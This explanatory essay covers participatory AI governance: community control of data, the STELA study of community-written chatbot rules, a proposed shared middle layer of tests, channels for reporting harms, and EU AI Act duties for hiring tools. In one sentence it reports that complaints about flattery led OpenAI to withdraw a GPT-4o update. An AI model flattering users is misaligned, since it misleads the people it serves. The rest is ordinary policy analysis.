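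Withholding data may mean that a speaker who already uses a commercial voice assistant waits longer for one that understands te reo Māori. But the community could decide whether withholding the data was worth the delay, a choice people rarely have in an ordinary consultation. It had this power because companies wanted its data and could not easily get it elsewhere, whereas rejected job applicants usually have nothing comparable to withhold.

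Despite this criticism, consultation can be useful. People with no power over a company can still tell it about a real fault, and fixing the fault may help them. The objection is strongest when the company presents their advice as consent. One way to tell advice from consent is to ask whether the participants could have stopped or changed the project, and whether anyone would have had to explain a decision to ignore them.

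Birhane and colleagues add that some decisions should not depend on participation organised by companies. People in a democracy have rights and can hold those who govern them to account, while participants in a company's workshop have only what the company chooses to offer. Questions such as whether the police may use a particular AI system therefore belong with elected governments and the law, however well a company consults.

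### Rules from four communities

Three of the researchers who wrote *Power to the People?* also worked on STELA, which tried to put affected communities' views into a form developers could use. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the team ran eight online discussion groups, two for each of four communities. The team wanted to write rules for chatbots and compare them with those developers had written.

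The team first asked experts on hateful speech to list common ways of insulting or stereotyping each community. A DeepMind language model then wrote conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked 6 to 10 for each session. They avoided very offensive examples, to spare the participants, and harmless ones, which would have left little to discuss. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, explained their ratings, discussed the conversations and then rated them again. At the end of each community's first session, participants named missing subjects, and the researchers used their answers to help choose conversations for the second.

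In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot says he is probably eligible. When he mentions that he has worked as a software engineer for five years, it tells him that he no longer counts as underprivileged. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might put someone off higher education. One thought it should have said that it couldn't judge and referred him to someone who could. A rater who only chose a different reply would not have recorded any of these reasons.

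Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what people had meant. The team then sorted these rules, and those for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2, into ten categories. Since a rule could belong to more than one category, the figures below are shares of all the labels assigned to each set of rules:

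| Category | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble, such as not making assumptions about the user | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The communities' rules focused more on how a chatbot should help than on what it must never say. Participants wanted sources for factual claims, an acknowledgement of uncertainty on complicated social questions, and context. When a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology jobs to unequal access to computers, one participant called the answer partly correct but said it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

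Some of the difference in the table probably comes from the examples the participants saw. The researchers had removed the most offensive ones, which would have prompted more rules against causing harm. Almost any discussion of stereotypes will produce rules about impartiality, and a conversation about a scholarship gives nobody a reason to mention the right to privacy. The developers had written their rules for every kind of conversation, so a fairer comparison would have asked them to write rules for the same examples.

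It is also unclear how much the results depend on the participants' experience of marginalisation, because STELA had no comparison group of people from outside these communities. When Anthropic consulted a broad sample of Americans in 2023, the participants also put more emphasis on objectivity and balance than the company had. People in general may want these things from a chatbot more than developers expect.

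The differences between the four communities are even less certain. Rules about being considerate received four of the 21 labels for the women's groups (19%) and three of the 30 for the Southeast Asian groups (10%). These counts are small, and the groups had also discussed different conversations. The specific rules are more informative than the percentages. Latino participants asked chatbots not to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants asked them not to infer race from skin colour. A developer can act on either request without knowing how common the view is.

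Bergman and colleagues do not describe the process as fully participatory. The participants did not write the rules, choose the conversations or talk to the chatbot themselves. In a separate review, experts in law, safety and human rights found some tensions between the communities' preferences and human rights. The researchers left the experts' suggestions out of the published rules to preserve what participants had said, but they think developers should sometimes defer to such experts. The researchers also did not train a model on the rules, so it is unknown whether the rules would reduce harm to the people who inspired them.

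### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues argue that communities can have only limited power over a general-purpose model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". One reason is that the companies that control these models have little commercial incentive to share decisions with outsiders, especially if they are not liable for what other businesses do with the models. The other reason, which would apply even if a university or a government built the model, is that people know most about the places where they live and work, while the model's builders are trying to make it work everywhere.

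One review rates existing methods on a scale that runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. RLHF ranks at the bottom in every respect, because raters can only choose between answers to questions that the developer has set. Collective Constitutional AI ranks somewhat higher, but its participants could not decide whether Anthropic should build or release a model, or what anyone could use it for.

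Suresh and colleagues therefore propose three layers. The foundation is the general-purpose model, and the surface is a particular application, such as a chatbot at one clinic. Between them is a "subfloor" of data, tests, rules and sometimes adapted models, shared across a whole field such as health care. Charities, unions, local governments or other organisations outside the AI company would own the subfloor.

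One of their hypothetical examples is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes. It has to understand many accents, and a mistake could affect a patient's treatment. A single clinic may not have enough recordings to test the software on every group of patients, and it would be wasteful for every clinic to try. In the middle layer, an organisation in a mostly Black community could collect recordings of African American English and work with Black midwives to identify dangers in maternity care. An organisation for Asian American immigrants could do the same for other accents and for mental health. Together, the two organisations could adapt a shared speech model and test it for both sets of problems.

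Each clinic would then start from those tests. Its own patients and staff could decide what else to check and whether they wanted the software at all, which would give them a chance to refuse a system before it affects them. The patients would also be well placed to answer, because the question would be about their own appointments.

The middle layer could also pressure the companies that build general-purpose models. A freelance journalist has little chance of negotiating with an AI company that trained on her articles, but a union could negotiate for thousands of writers at once and offer to license their work for payment, much as the Māori community's control of its recordings gave it something to bargain with.

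For the hiring tool, disability organisations, unions and employment lawyers could maintain a shared set of test applications, including pairs that are identical except for a gap in employment. If a tool consistently scored the version with the gap lower, the tests would reveal the problem without anyone having to find the 40 rejected applicants. An employer could run the tests before buying the tool, and local jobseekers could help decide whether to use it.

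This is probably the most practical answer to the problem of unknown uses, but somebody has to pay for the middle layer, and employers need a reason to use its tests. The organisations that run it may not represent everyone affected. A union, for instance, mainly represents people who already have jobs. A tool built on a general-purpose model can also inherit the model's faults, and an update to the model may change how the tool behaves, so the tests would need repeating.

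Suresh and colleagues based their examples on current uses of AI and discussed each with an expert in the field, but they have not tested the proposal. A trial could give some clinics the shared tests and compare the errors their patients experienced with those at clinics that chose software in the usual way.

### Reporting a problem after release

Consultation beforehand will always miss some problems, so people also need a way to report them later. The simplest way is a button or form inside the product, which records the exact response that caused the trouble. Only users of the product can reach it, though. The recruiter could report a score she thought was wrong, but the applicant can't see the score or use the form.

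Anyone can report harm involving AI to a public incident database such as the AI Incident Database, even if they have never used the system. Most entries rely on news coverage, which favours dramatic or unusual events. A fatal self-driving car crash will probably get an entry, while thousands of slightly unfair rejections may never get one. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how common different harms are, though the database can help developers avoid repeating known failures.

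Another channel is for people who deliberately look for faults. Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes similar procedures for general-purpose AI. Researchers would submit a standard report with enough detail for the company to reproduce the fault. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of problems, not just security, and promise not to take legal action against people who had followed the rules. A shared system would pass reports to other companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

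The scheme would help a researcher who tested the hiring tool with pairs of applications and found that it penalised gaps in employment. It would help an applicant less, because an applicant has only a rejection email and cannot reproduce the problem. An advocacy organisation could collect applicants' suspicions and ask a researcher to test them.

An appeal is different because it can help the person who makes it. Someone who thinks a decision was wrong asks a person to review it. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some decisions made entirely by automated means. But an employer can correct one decision without telling anyone who could fix the system that made it.

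Information can be lost at every step between the applicant and the model. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 500 people and one in ten of them suspects the software and complains. The employer passes one in five of these complaints to the tool's supplier, and the supplier passes one in five of those it receives to the model's developer:

500 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 2

The developer has heard from two people. The supplier and the employer behaved no worse than many busy organisations do, but the developer could easily dismiss the two as isolated cases.

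In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls on organisations to let both users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes, and to include this feedback when they evaluate their systems (Measure 3.3). Including feedback in evaluations matters most, because it means an organisation has to consider complaints when it judges how well a system works, rather than just collect them. But the framework is voluntary, and it gives an applicant no right to an answer.

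Reports can change a system. In April 2025, complaints about flattery helped lead OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, users petitioned for the old model and OpenAI brought it back. In both cases, many people noticed the same change at about the same time and could discuss it publicly. They were also customers, and the company did not want to lose them.

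People affected by a hiring tool each get a separate rejection, and the supplier loses no income if they are unhappy. To show that its reporting channel worked for them, a company could publish how many reports came from non-users, how many of those led to a change, and how long the change took. A count of reports alone would be ambiguous, since a low number could mean that the system was harmless or that nobody knew where to complain.

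### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these channels compulsory. It distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. In this example, the employer is the deployer. The Act treats most tools for selecting job applicants as high-risk, and four of its articles could help the applicant:

| Article | Who must act | What it provides |
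|---|---|---|
| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | They monitor how a system performs after release |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | They report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |
| 85 | National authorities | Anyone can complain to them about a suspected breach of the Act |
| 86 | Deployers of most kinds of high-risk system outside regulated products | They explain the system's role in a decision, and the main reasons for it, to someone it has seriously affected |

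Articles 72 and 73 depend on what the provider finds out. Article 72 requires a provider to collect data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, according to *CHAPTER IX*, a copy of the original text from the law firm Hannes Snellman. Rejected applicants could be one of those sources, but the provider can probably meet the duty by asking recruiters. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, and could use them to recommend that providers ask the people a system assesses.

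A serious incident under Article 73 can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work. But the 15 days start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and in the example of the 40 applicants, nobody is aware of it.

Articles 85 and 86 give rights to individuals. Under Article 85, a person can complain about a system without having used it or been harmed by it, and the authority must take the complaint into account. Neither article entitles the person to a new decision, but an explanation under Article 86 may give an applicant the evidence she needs to challenge the decision under another law.

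The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 left that date in place for these four articles but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For hiring tools and other systems in fields such as education and migration, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, the reason given for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready.

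Articles 72, 73 and 86 are therefore formally in force, but they probably cannot help a job applicant before December 2027, because no hiring tool counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Employers' duty to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system is also postponed. Article 85 is more useful now because it lets people complain about breaches of rules that already apply. For example, an employee could report software that infers workers' emotions, which the Act already bans except for medical or safety reasons.

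Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged tool for years without the rules covering it. A tool that learns continually from its users could come under the rules if its many small updates together count as a significant change.

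An applicant may also have trouble working out where to complain. The amendments made the EU's AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities generally handle the rest. A complaint about the hiring tool would usually go to the AI Office if the model's developer sold the tool itself, but to a national authority if a small company built it on somebody else's model. The AI Office may use its powers in response to an individual's complaint, but the new article on these complaints sets no deadline for saying whether it will act. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a case, the office must say so within four months.

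Even a full explanation of one rejection would not reveal that the tool had marked down 40 people for the same reason, because someone has to compare cases to find that out. The amended Article 77 gives national bodies that enforce equality law, among others, the power to get documents about an AI system when they need them for their work. They get the documents through the authorities that supervise the system, which must request them from the provider or the employer if necessary. An equality body that heard from three or four applicants with gaps in their employment could use this power to find out how the tool had treated the others.
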